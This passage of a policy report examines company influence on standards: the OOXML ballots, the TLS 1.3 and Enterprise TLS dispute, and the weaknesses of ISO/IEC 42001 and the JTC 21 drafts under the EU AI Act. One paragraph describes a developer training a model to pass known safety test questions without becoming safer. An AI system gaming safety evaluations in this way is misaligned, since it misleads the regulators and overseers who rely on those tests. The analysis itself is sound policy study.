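The approved standard has a strict version and a transitional one, which keeps older features so that existing Microsoft documents still work. Office later saved files in the transitional version by default. The strict version gave critics a cleaner format, but Microsoft could follow the standard without making its customers use that version.

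Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, questioning whether countries had seen the final revisions before voting, or had enough time to study them (Mackie, 2008, *OOXML Reaffirmed, ISO/IEC Reject Appeals*). According to pbokelly (2008), in *ISO TMB Recommends Rejection of OOXML Appeals*, the heads of ISO and IEC advised their technical boards to reject the appeals because the project had followed JTC 1's rules. The alternative was a conciliation panel (ballot paper published by Groklaw, 2008).

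The boards dropped all four appeals on 15 August. Countries had complained that a majority rushed them, but their appeals needed the support of two-thirds of the boards' members to go further. ISO and IEC had still not released the final text to the public, as the standards blog ConsortiumInfo pointed out in *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals*.

The rules gave opponents real power in 2007, when they stopped a draft from Microsoft, one of the world's largest software companies, and forced it to address their comments. But blocking a text repeatedly is much harder than blocking it once. Microsoft needed to change only some of the votes, and it had the resources to keep trying to change them for another six months.

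### Banks and the encryption of internet traffic

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts traffic between, for example, a browser and a bank's website. In earlier versions, a company could use RSA key exchange, in which the server's long-term private key could decrypt every connection. Many banks put copies of that key on monitoring devices inside their networks. The devices decrypted the traffic to look for fraud, malware and faults.

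The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) dropped this method from the new version, TLS 1.3. Instead, the server uses a technique called Diffie-Hellman to create a temporary key for each connection, then discards it. Thieves who record the traffic and steal the server's long-term key a year later still can't read what they recorded. Engineers call this property forward secrecy.

In September 2016, with the design nearly finished, a group representing about 100 large American financial companies asked the IETF to wait. Its letter, by Kennedy, said that banks had to keep some employees' communications for investigators and would suffer "unacceptable outage times" if they could not inspect traffic. It also described the drawbacks of the alternatives: software on every machine would be hard to maintain, and an employee under supervision could tamper with it, while devices that decrypt and re-encrypt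 traffic in the network would slow it down. In November, *TLS Visibility Inside the Data Center* (Fenter and Witty, 2016) asked the IETF to work with companies on a standard solution.

The companies' supporters first proposed letting a server reuse one Diffie-Hellman key for all its connections and share it with the monitoring devices. Browsers would not have needed to change, because they could treat the connection as ordinary TLS 1.3. The IETF gauges opinion in a room by asking people to hum, and at a meeting in July 2017 the chairs asked for hums for and against working on the problem. The room was evenly split, according to Housley (2017), a former IETF chair who was advising the financial companies.

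Opponents objected that nothing technical could confine the method to a company's own network, so someone could use it to wiretap ordinary internet traffic. *Strengthening Internet Security and Accommodating Data Center Requirements* (2017), a personal view on the IETF's blog, acknowledged this risk while arguing for a separate solution for data centres.

Housley and Droms (2017) then offered a compromise in *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* that required both the user's software and the server to agree to the monitoring. When the chairs scheduled it for discussion in March 2018, an opponent objected in *TLS@IETF101 Agenda Posted* (2018) that the earlier meeting had shown a clear lack of consensus to work on the subject. A reply in the same thread pointed out that there had been no consensus to stop discussing it either.

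At the March meeting in London, participants objected that the key might go to more than one party, that governments could demand copies, and that nobody had formally analysed the security of the design. One participant suggested limiting it to connections between servers in a data centre, but was told that some companies needed it for other connections too. *Better Cyber Security Problematic, Says US Financial Industry* (Ermert, 2018) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre hummed loudly in favour. The IETF minutes (2018) record "no consensus to adopt".

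A consensus rule favours the text already in the draft. Here that was the stricter text, and the banks wanted to change it, so disagreement counted against them. If RSA key exchange had still been in the draft and privacy advocates had needed consensus to remove it, an evenly split committee might have kept it.

### The move to ETSI

After the vote in London, Housley noted that the financial industry could turn to another standards body, such as ETSI, a practice often called forum shopping. According to the digital rights group EFF, ETSI had been working on a variant since 2017, so the variant's supporters had an alternative well before the IETF's final refusal.

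ETSI published the variant in October 2018 as Enterprise TLS. In a press release, ETSI (2018) described it as "created by industry, for industry" and said it would spare users from going back to older, less secure protocols. The server had to use a fixed key, as in the proposal the IETF had not taken up. A clause quoted in *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management* (Belyavsky, 2018) also required the server to include a notice in its certificate that the variant was in use.

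That notice was weaker than the consent Housley had offered the IETF. Ordinary TLS 1.3 software could connect without recognizing the notice, and the specification let operators leave it out in "some essential circumstances". Popov (2018) pointed out that if browsers started refusing connections to these servers, some operators would probably count that as an essential circumstance.

In December, the IETF's security directors complained that the fixed key made the variant a different protocol and that calling it TLS would confuse people (IETF, 2018). ETSI (2019) agreed to rename it Enterprise Transport Security but kept the design, saying that the work met needs members had brought to the committee. Companies can join ETSI directly, so those members include the firms that wanted the variant or could sell equipment for it.

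The IETF could not stop ETSI, but its refusal still had some effect. The main TLS 1.3 standard kept forward secrecy, and the variant could not use the TLS name. A public database of software flaws listed the variant's lack of forward secrecy as a medium-severity vulnerability, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2019-9191* (2019). A bank's security officer who chose the variant would have had to explain that listing to auditors.

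Its supporters also took the idea to the US standards agency, NIST. Slides on the agency's website (NIST, 2021) propose the ETSI variant as the solution for data centres. A draft guide by NIST (2023) included Diffie-Hellman keys with a limited lifetime as one of two ways to inspect traffic. The final guide, by NIST (2025), demonstrates several methods that comply with TLS 1.3. After nine years, companies had official guidance on inspecting their own traffic, and the protocol everyone else uses had not become weaker. This outcome is better than the ETSI variant alone would suggest, and perhaps fair, since the banks' monitoring had real security purposes.

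### How AI safety standards compare

| | Cigarette testing | Office Open XML | TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could check the result | Laboratories, but not smokers | Programmers who read the format | Security engineers, but few ordinary users |
| Who opposed the companies | Health groups, mostly outside the committee | Supporters of a rival format, and several countries | Engineers in the working group |
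| Whether law depended on it | Yes, EU limits require the ISO test | No, but approval helped with public contracts | No, though banks had legal duties to keep records |
| What the companies got | A favourable test that EU law still uses | Approval on the second ballot | Refusal at the IETF, a variant from ETSI |

AI safety standards resemble the cigarette test in that a lenient test can suit every developer. If a test for dangerous capabilities is too easy, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all save money, and none loses customers to the others because of it. By contrast, a document format that favours Microsoft harms its rivals, so they have a reason to organise against it. AI developers might still fight over a test that only one of them could pass easily, as Philip Morris did over Barclay.

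A developer can also design its product to pass the test. Cigarette makers put holes in their filters, which the testing machine left uncovered. Similarly, an AI developer that knows which questions a standard contains can train its model to answer them safely without making it safer elsewhere. This may be harder for outsiders to detect than the filter design was for the Dutch institute, which could buy a packet of cigarettes and cover the holes. A full test of a frontier model may require access that only the developer can give, sometimes before release.

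The AI committees are more mixed than ISO's tobacco committee was. Companies and consultancies probably make up about half of JTC 21, compared with the four-fifths that the Philip Morris employee estimated for the tobacco committee. But JTC 21's work is less open than the TLS debate, which anyone could follow on a public mailing list and object to before the text was final. An outside expert may not hear of a weak clause in a JTC 21 draft until the enquiry.

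EU law will depend on AI standards, though less rigidly than it depends on the cigarette test. The tobacco directive makes one method compulsory, so a cigarette that passes it is within the limits even if smokers inhale far more. Following a cited AI standard gives only a presumption of conformity, which a regulator with good evidence can rebut. If the AI Act had made one test the only valid one for dangerous capabilities, evidence from a better test might have counted for as little as the Dutch institute's did.

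Moving to a friendlier standards body would help a developer much less in Europe than in the United States. A company that dislikes a JTC 21 draft can help write another standard elsewhere, but following that standard would not by itself give the company a presumption of conformity. In California, a developer could cite a lenient industry document in its safety framework instead of a strict ISO standard.

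These three cases cannot be used to estimate how often companies weaken standards. ISO alone had more than 17,000 standards in 2008, and these cases are well known because of lawsuits, a commercial rivalry and an unusually open archive. A committee that quietly weakened a safety rule, or quietly refused to, would probably leave no such record. This section includes the TLS case because the companies lost the first round, so one refusal in three is not evidence of how often committees refuse. An estimate would need a random sample of safety standards, with their successive drafts and the employers of the people who changed them. CEN and CENELEC publish neither the drafts nor the employers for the AI Act standards.

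## What the AI standards written so far require

ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, both published in 2023, are SC 42's main standards on managing the risks of AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, while ISO/IEC 23894 only gives advice on risk management, and neither limits how dangerous an AI system may be.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to the company

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO's standards on quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). It requires managers to write an AI policy, set objectives, assign responsibilities, assess risks and choose measures to reduce them. They must then run internal audits to check whether the measures work, and correct any problems. The same requirements apply to a hospital that uses one AI tool and to a company that trains frontier models.

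An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from or giving outsiders a way to report harm. A company doesn't have to apply them all. It compares its own measures with the list and writes a "statement of applicability", which gives a reason for including or leaving out each control.

| Subject | What the company must do | What it may choose | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
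| Coverage | State which activities the system covers | The activities | Whether the certificate matches the statement |
| Risk assessment | Identify, analyse and rank risks by a repeatable method | The method, and how much risk is acceptable | Whether the company applied its own method |
| Effects on people | Assess the consequences for individuals, groups and society | How deeply to look, and what to do about the findings | Whether the assessment exists and fed into the risk assessment |
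| Testing | Define tests and criteria, or justify leaving this control out | The tests and the pass marks | Test records |
| Remaining risk | Get managers' approval | How much to accept | The approval |

Suppose a developer decides to release any model that gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent in fewer than half of test attempts. If the developer documented this criterion, applied it and had managers approve the result, an auditor would have trouble finding a breach of ISO/IEC 42001, unless the criterion contradicted the company's own policy or the law. The auditor could more easily fail a cautious developer that forgot to document its tests.

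ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, mentions it. The standard may make audits more consistent, but it does not set a threshold that a model must meet to pass.

ISO/IEC 42001 still requires careless companies to start listing the ways their products could hurt people, and the written record may later help a regulator or a court.

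### The advice in ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO's general risk management guidance, ISO 31000, to AI. It recommends that an organisation define the scope of its risk management, identify risks, analyse how likely and serious they are, decide which need attention, and reduce and monitor them. Annexes list common objectives and sources of risk, such as poor training data or a high degree of automation, and match the steps to the stages of an AI system's life.

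The standard contains only recommendations, so a company cannot violate it and an auditor cannot certify anyone against it. If a company used it as its risk assessment method under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor could check whether the company followed the steps it had chosen. Engineers new to the subject would learn where to look for risks, but not how to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

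### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system and lists 13 things it must include, from testing procedures to the reporting of serious incidents. The European Commission assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve as this system and found "foundational differences" in what "risk" means and what the management system is for.

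ISO 31000 and the AI standards that follow it define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and the effect can be good or bad. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ISO/IEC Guide 51, which was written for safety standards and defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. The AI Act's concern with health, safety and fundamental rights is much closer to Guide 51.

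ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess effects on people but, unlike the AI Act, lets it weigh those effects against its own costs. Suppose a firm discovers that its exam-marking software unfairly takes marks off dyslexic pupils. Complaints would cost the firm about €40,000 a year, and a fix would cost €300,000. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the firm must record the harm, but its managers can accept the risk if it fits the criteria they have set. Under the AI Act, the firm must reduce risks to people's rights as far as is technically feasible, and saving money does not justify leaving pupils with the wrong marks.

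ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 17 also have different purposes. The standard helps an organisation reach its own objectives for AI, while Article 17 is meant to ensure that the provider complies with the Act. For instance, one of the standard's 38 controls covers a plan for telling users about incidents, whereas Article 17 requires procedures for telling the authorities.

The rejection supports part of the critics' case, since an international standard that large technology companies promoted for this role was too weak for it. The Commission rejected a standard that let a firm judge by its own objectives whether the remaining risk was acceptable. But Article 17 does not set a numerical limit on risk either, and providers under the Act still make the initial judgment themselves.

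### The European standards on quality and risk

JTC 21 instead wrote EN 18286, which applies to providers of AI systems in any sector. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an overview by the law firm CMS, notes that the draft (prEN 18286) expressly redefined "quality" around regulatory compliance. This solves the problem with ISO/IEC 42001's objectives, because a company can no longer count a profitable but unlawful product as a success. It also means the standard can be only as demanding as the rules it refers to.

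The consumer group ANEC, whose experts worked on the standard from the beginning, supports it. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports ANEC's view that the standard turns legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify, and that it will give consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. ANEC has opposed industry on other points, which gives its support some weight, but the standard only lets others verify processes.

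The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is meant to support Article 9 of the Act. It matters more for a product's safety than EN 18286 does, because it deals with the dangers of a particular system rather than the provider's procedures. The exam-marking firm would use EN 18286 to set up a procedure for testing each update and to put someone in charge of it. It would use prEN 18228 to identify the risk that dyslexic pupils could lose marks, reduce that risk and test the result. Article 9 also covers foreseeable misuse and requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds that they have defined in advance.

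The Act thus requires thresholds but lets the provider choose them. The standard could narrow that choice, but perhaps not by much, because Pouget and Zuhdi found that standard setters were reluctant to fix acceptable levels of risk to fundamental rights. The catalogue of risks that the working group took out of the draft has become a separate project, a "Check List for AI Risks Management". It will be a technical report, which contains information but no requirements, so a provider that overlooks a risk on the checklist will not have broken the standard for that reason alone.

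By July 2026 JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more, according to Portail Qualité. The table combines its list of the main standards with the dates Danish Standards gave that month, and adds the later publication and citation of EN 18286.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| EN 18274 | Competence of professional AI ethicists | Published 2026 |
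| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Consultation until 20 August |
| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy of computer vision tasks | Consultation until 16 July |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision systems | Consultation over, comments under review |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |
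| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development |
| prEN 18287 | Environmental impact | In development |

Of these, the Commission is known to have cited only EN 18286, in Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission's request for the standards described the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15. That range leaves out Article 17, which adds to the doubt about how useful EN 18286 would be in court.

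The only European standard with legal force so far covers procedures. The standards most likely to contain numerical requirements, such as those on bias, cybersecurity and data quality, were all still drafts in July, so it is too early to say whether the European standards as a group are weak.

### Frontier safety in standards, the Code and company policies

None of the documents in that table deals specifically with the dangers of frontier models. The next table compares the formal standards with the EU's Code of Practice and the companies' own policies across six topics that developers' safety frameworks commonly address.

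| Matter | Formal standards (ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC) | Code of Practice | Company safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | None published. The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI testing in general | Tests for four named risks and any others the signatory identifies | Tests for the capabilities the company has chosen |
| Thresholds that stop release | None. Under ISO/IEC 42001 the company sets its own criteria | Signatory sets risk tiers and proceeds only if the risk is acceptable | Company sets thresholds and can revise them |
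| Security of model weights | None specific to weights. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security in general | Protection at least against insiders and outside attackers other than states | Usually stricter security for more capable models |
| Loss of control | None published. Drafts cover human oversight | One of the four named risks | Mostly thresholds for autonomy or automated AI research |
| Outside evaluation | None for models. ISO/IEC 42006 covers auditors of management systems | Normally required, with exceptions | Company decides |
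| Incident reporting | Partial. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on informing users | Report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No common deadline |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them has the model. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that a company manages information security, but not that it could keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing its weights. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts and held a workshop to rank what the field needs. Participants ranked hardware to protect a running model's weights and code fourth in importance, protocols for auditing AI companies' security seventh, and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Specifications for top-level security testing came second in value for money. The paper also calls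 for technical standards that set measurable baselines.

Three of the lead researchers work for Irregular, which sells such tests and audits, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendations. In this case, the commercial interest favours more demanding standards.

The Code is furthest ahead of ISO and IEC on incident reporting. SC 42 has a project, ISO/IEC 25870, on the data that an AI incident report should contain. Meanwhile, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

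The Code is also more specific about who is responsible for a risk. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assign responsibilities but largely lets it choose the roles. The Code specifies four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that it works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a detailed checklist for putting this into practice, drawing on other safety-critical industries. It was published 15 months after the Code, less than half the time ISO and IEC allow for a new standard to reach its final vote.

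Companies' current methods would not necessarily make a good standard. The frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry has used them since 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the AI versions mostly focus on whether a finished model shows dangerous abilities. In aviation, a safety case starts with the design. Engineers consider an engine safe because of the decisions they made throughout its development, and a bird-strike test is only one step in the argument.

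One published template gave evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. If SC 42 had standardized this practice in 2025, it might have entrenched a method that safety engineers already considered incomplete.

### Roberts and Ziosi's fifty interviews

Roberts and Ziosi (2025) studied how well the formal bodies could fill these gaps. They interviewed 50 AI standards experts, because there is hardly any public data on who proposes, drafts or adopts standards. People who write standards have an interest in more of them, and one interviewee said that to some standards writers "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO". To guard against this bias, Roberts and Ziosi chose people with views as different as possible: members of the traditional standards bodies, people at rival organisations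 such as industry consortia, and users of standards in government and business.

In their study, Roberts and Ziosi examined the existing AI standards, and asked whether they suit advanced AI and whether standards bodies are the right organisations to fill the gaps. They concentrated on harmful bias in large language models, a complex problem, but one that researchers have studied for years. They don't present this case as representative of all AI risks.

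Most interviewees thought standards could do some good, and they said the traditional bodies had a strong reputation and sound procedures. They also described four problems.

Few companies adopt the standards, though ISO/IEC 42001 was an exception. Industry consortia and government AI institutes also publish guidance that overlaps with the formal standards, and interviewees felt overwhelmed by the choice. Certification might help, but language models change so often that a certificate could lose its value soon after a company gets it. Model developers also have no obvious dominant customer that could force them to comply, as a supermarket chain can with its suppliers.

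Standards bodies also had difficulty with values, because they have little experience with questions such as what counts as fair. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report on bias, avoids the issue by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy. That works for a tool that misreads dark-skinned faces, but it is less help with a hiring tool that accurately predicts the decisions of a prejudiced manager.

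Participation was uneven, although SC 42 had grown to 45 participating and 25 observing countries and one interviewee said AI standards work was the most diverse they had known. Small firms, civil society and countries in the Global South had too little money and time to take part properly.

Finally, AI is complicated and changes quickly. Interviewees said an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to write. ISO/IEC TS 12791, on treating unwanted bias, covers systems that sort people or things into categories or predict a number. A committee can check such a system for bias by, for example, counting how many women it shortlists. Chatbots are harder to assess because they produce text on any subject, and the experts have not yet agreed on what a fair set of answers would look like.

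The findings on speed probably also apply to dangerous capabilities, perhaps more strongly, because the tests are newer. The findings on values may apply less. Countries have different equality laws, but hardly any government wants a chatbot to explain how to spread a disease, so a committee might agree more easily on which outcome to prevent. It could still disagree about how much proof to require. The study reports what "several" or "multiple" interviewees said, without counts, so it is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

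### The 2026 review of open problems

In April 2026 Ziosi and a larger group of researchers, mostly from universities and non-profits, published a review of unsolved problems in frontier AI risk management. They reviewed the literature on each stage of the process: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, deciding which are acceptable and reducing them. For each problem they named who was best placed to work on it, such as developers, regulators or standards bodies. They deliberately proposed no solutions, but keep an online list that others can use.

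They sorted the problems by cause: scientists do not agree on an answer, frontier developers' practices conflict with established risk management (as Feakins and colleagues argue about safety cases), or companies fail to do what everyone agrees should be done.

The early stages show why ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 fit frontier models badly. Both date from a time when most AI systems did one job, and a risk assessment normally starts from the system's intended use. A company that sells software for reading X-rays can describe that use in a sentence, but a general-purpose model has no single use, so its developer has to consider what people might do with it by mistake or on purpose. According to the review, methods for anticipating misuse remain immature. Published documents that describe a model's intended uses and limits could help, but companies adopt them unevenly, and most do not systematically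 list the ways people could misuse their systems.

A standard could address the last of these failures now. Requiring a developer to write the list takes no new science, even if nobody can promise that the list is complete. Setting a common threshold for unacceptable risk is much harder while experts disagree about how to measure the risk.

The review does not rank the areas it covers, and an area with few listed problems may be one that nobody has studied closely. The review also leaves out monitoring, communication and reporting to keep its size manageable, so it contributes little on incident reports.

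### Company influence, immature measurement or scope

The freedom that ISO/IEC 42001 gives companies may not result from their influence, even though a Microsoft employee edited the text. ISO's other management system standards leave similar choices to the organisation, and so does ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the levels. There is stronger evidence of company influence in large firms' attempts to use ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to comply with the AI Act than in their role in writing it.

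In Europe, formal standards do not cover frontier models because the Commission requested standards only for high-risk AI systems. The AI Act treats general-purpose models separately, regulating them according to their capabilities and AI systems according to their risks (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). Without a request covering these models, JTC 21 could not have written a harmonised standard on loss of control, even if all its experts had wanted one.

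SC 42 had no such restriction. Timing partly explains the gap in its standards, because ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, three months after Anthropic adopted capability thresholds. But timing doesn't explain why the gap has lasted, since any national body could have proposed a standard on dangerous-capability tests in the years that followed. The closest thing so far is the American project that INCITS opened in June 2026. OpenAI and similar companies have been largely absent from the committees, so the gap looks more like neglect than a campaign to keep the subject out.

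Immature measurement helps explain why the standards lack numerical thresholds, since nobody knows what score on which test would show that a developer could lose control of a model. It is a weaker explanation for why they lack duties, since the Code requires developers to assess that risk without prescribing a score. The newsletter adamleonsmith also gives immature measurement as one reason for the delays at JTC 21, where the Commission had asked for standards on subjects with no established state of the art. Engineers know how to measure cement, however, and the same newsletter points out that the revision of a European cement standard has gone on for more than a decade.

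A committee could already require a developer to encrypt its model weights and limit who has access to them, but some of the security hardware that Gekker and colleagues' participants wanted does not exist yet.

Requirements for outside evaluation and incident reporting depend least on new science. A standard could require a developer to hire an independent tester before release, or to report a serious incident within 15 days, and an auditor could check both from the paperwork. If SC 42 takes up these subjects but lets the developer choose the tester and the deadline, company influence will be a much better explanation for weak requirements than it is today. ISO/IEC 25870 may be an early case, but its title covers only the contents of an incident report, so the committee could finish it without deciding when anyone has to send one.

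## Ways to keep safety standards from being weak

The European Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet the AI Act, which shows that a public authority can stop a weak standard from gaining legal force. Getting a committee to write a strong standard is harder. Reformers have proposed changes to who writes standards, how committees work, what the text contains and who checks compliance. Most of these changes would take time, and some would give governments more control.

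### The Commission's controls over European standards

| Control | Who decides | Used on AI standards? | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for standards | Commission | Yes, in 2023 and 2025 | A vague standard can satisfy a vague request |
| Observers in JTC 21 | Commission | Yes, seven officials | They have no vote and do not draft |
| Review against a checklist | Commission | Yes, on every draft in February 2025 | A clear, testable clause can still be lax |
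| Refusal to cite | Commission | No known refusal of a finished JTC 21 standard | A deadline makes refusal costly |
| Formal objection | Parliament or a member state objects, the Commission decides | No known case | The Commission reviews its own decision |
| Common specifications | Commission, with a vote by member states | No | The Commission can act only after the standards bodies fall short |

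The standardisation request is the Commission's best chance to ask for something measurable, because officials later check the finished standard against it. If the request specifies tests with a minimum result, officials can reject a standard that lets each provider choose its own pass mark. But the Commission cannot ask for much more than the AI Act requires, and the Act often requires only what is "appropriate".

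Observers can catch problems early. The European Commission says that when it relied on outside consultants, standards often failed at the end because of faults nobody had pointed out during drafting. But observers cannot settle technical questions, such as whether 50 or 500 test attempts are enough.

The checklist, which the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC, is more demanding than one might expect from the standards written so far. Requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible and show objectively whether a product complies. Requirements should also apply to the product, not to its maker's competence or resources. A clause such as "the developer tests the safeguards appropriately" would clearly fail, but one that let a model help with 900 of every 1,000 harmful requests would be clear and reproducible. To reject that clause, officials would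 have to rely on their broader duty to check that a standard gives the protection the law requires.

When officials applied this checklist to all the draft harmonised standards in February 2025, they found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission says the exercise showed JTC 21's experts which gaps remained. In its account to the Ombudsman, it does not name the drafts with problems or say whether they had too much or too little detail, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review made any draft stricter. The Commission could publish a summary of such findings without releasing the drafts.

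Refusing to cite a standard is the Commission's strongest power, but it becomes harder to use as the deadline approaches. The main high-risk rules apply from December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. If a mediocre standard on risk management is submitted that autumn, refusing to cite it would leave thousands of companies without a presumption of conformity just as their duties begin. Experts who know this have less reason to improve the draft.

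After the Commission cites a standard, Parliament or a member state can object that it does not fully meet the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. A restriction could remove the presumption of conformity from one lax clause and leave the rest of the standard in place. EN 18286 gained legal effect only in October 2026, so there has been little to object to. By the time anyone objects, companies may already have built their compliance work around the standard.

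### Common specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Commission write technical requirements itself. It can do so only if it has asked the standards bodies for a standard and they have refused, missed the deadline, or produced one that deals inadequately with fundamental rights or departs from the request. There must also be no suitable standard already cited or expected within a reasonable time. The Commission has to consult the Act's advisory forum, and member states vote on the draft.

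Companies that follow common specifications get a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's official text of *Article 41* extends this presumption to general-purpose models. But the Commission does not appear to have requested a standard on models with systemic risk, so it cannot yet adopt common specifications for them.

In February 2026, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications for AI. It said it valued standardisation because it reflects the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society. It also said it might issue guidance to fill gaps left by delays to the standards, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reports that officials gave EU lawmakers a similar answer.

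Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) argues in its *Policy brief* that common specifications should be reserved for well-defined exceptional cases. It warns that adopting them before the EU reforms its standardisation rules could cause fragmentation and uncertainty, and that questions of copyright and international compatibility remain unresolved. The Commission would also need enough technical staff to write good specifications, and it could face political pressure to make them lenient.

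But the Commission's reluctance makes it safer for companies in JTC 21 to refuse to compromise, because they have less reason to fear a stricter text from it.

The Commission has not announced any common specifications for AI since February, but in October it proposed a new law on standardisation. The law would repeal the current regulation, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026). *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) says the proposal sets clearer deadlines and treats common specifications as a "targeted fallback measure". Companies could use interim documents to support compliance while a full standard is in progress. The Commission could also make more use of specifications from outside the recognised standards bodies, under certain conditions.

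Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal. The provision on outside specifications could help the Commission quickly adopt a good test from an independent laboratory. It could also let companies comply with European rules sooner by using specifications from SAFA, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. The conditions for adopting a specification should therefore cover who funded and wrote it, as well as its technical quality.

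### Settled questions for committees, new tests for faster bodies

Roberts and Ziosi propose dividing standards work by how well experts understand each problem. ISO and IEC would write fairly general standards on well-understood "trailing-edge" problems. Faster institutions, such as industry consortia and government AI institutes, would write detailed technical specifications for "leading-edge" problems, such as how to test the newest models.

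Manufacturers can build and test a shipping container using a standard that gives its dimensions and loads. A fixed specification like this would not be enough for an advanced AI model, because test methods change faster than committees can vote on them and some of the model's properties may appear only after release.

Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives. Newer bodies could replace ISO and IEC, as the IETF largely did for the internet. But internet companies agreed on standards because they needed to connect their networks, and safety standards lack that incentive. ISO and IEC also have established certification systems and a role in supporting regulation. Alternatively, ISO and IEC could use their fast-track procedures more, but Roberts and Ziosi thought these would still be too slow and that lighter scrutiny would make corporate capture easier.

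Under this proposal, SC 42 could require every developer to test a model's hacking skills before release, using a method that a recognised institute had updated within the past six months. When the test became too easy for new models, the institute could replace it in weeks, without a vote by the countries in SC 42.

The institute would then decide how strict the requirement was. If SC 42 accepted any published method, a developer could pick the easiest. If it recognised only industry consortia, the companies would help write the part that matters most. It would be safer to recognise only institutes that do not depend on developers for money, though this would exclude some of the people who know the models best. A regulator would also have to accept that an outside body could change what compliance involved.

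The ISO/IEC AI committee already has some of the links it needs, through liaisons with MLCommons and the Partnership on AI. Roberts and Ziosi found that the committee's relationships with government AI institutes appeared weak, although those institutes were already developing methods for evaluating models.

### Three roles for AI safety institutes

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that government institutes are well suited to helping develop these standards because they have technical staff, a public mandate and international contacts. It compares three ways for the institutes to cooperate, based on responsiveness (how quickly a group can write and revise standards) and legitimacy (which depends on whether a broad range of countries and interests takes part).

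| Model | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier AI |
| The United States and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Globally inclusive, through SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

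The Seoul signatories are the EU and ten countries, including the US, the UK and Japan. Their institutes could agree on standards among themselves and then submit them to SC 42. Most of the institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff. China and many poorer countries might reject standards that they had no part in writing and saw only after the others had agreed on them.

Talks between the US and China would involve the two countries with the most powerful AI industries, but would probably be private, with little input from companies, civil society or other countries. The US distrusts China's role in standards bodies, and China may not want to join a group made up mainly of US allies. Incident response is a sensible place to start, since both sides would want to be warned of an incident even if they disagree about acceptable risk.

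The third model would be the easiest to set up because SC 42 already exists. An institute could advise its national body or have one of its experts appointed to a working group. The paper suggests this could help prevent industry capture, because national bodies often lack deep AI expertise and rely on whoever offers it.

These ratings are judgements, and some are now outdated. The first model depends on its members having similar values and appetite for risk, which is doubtful now that the US institute's job includes opposing burdensome foreign rules. The example for the third model is also odd, since the paper notes that NIST thought interpretability needed more basic research before it was standardised.

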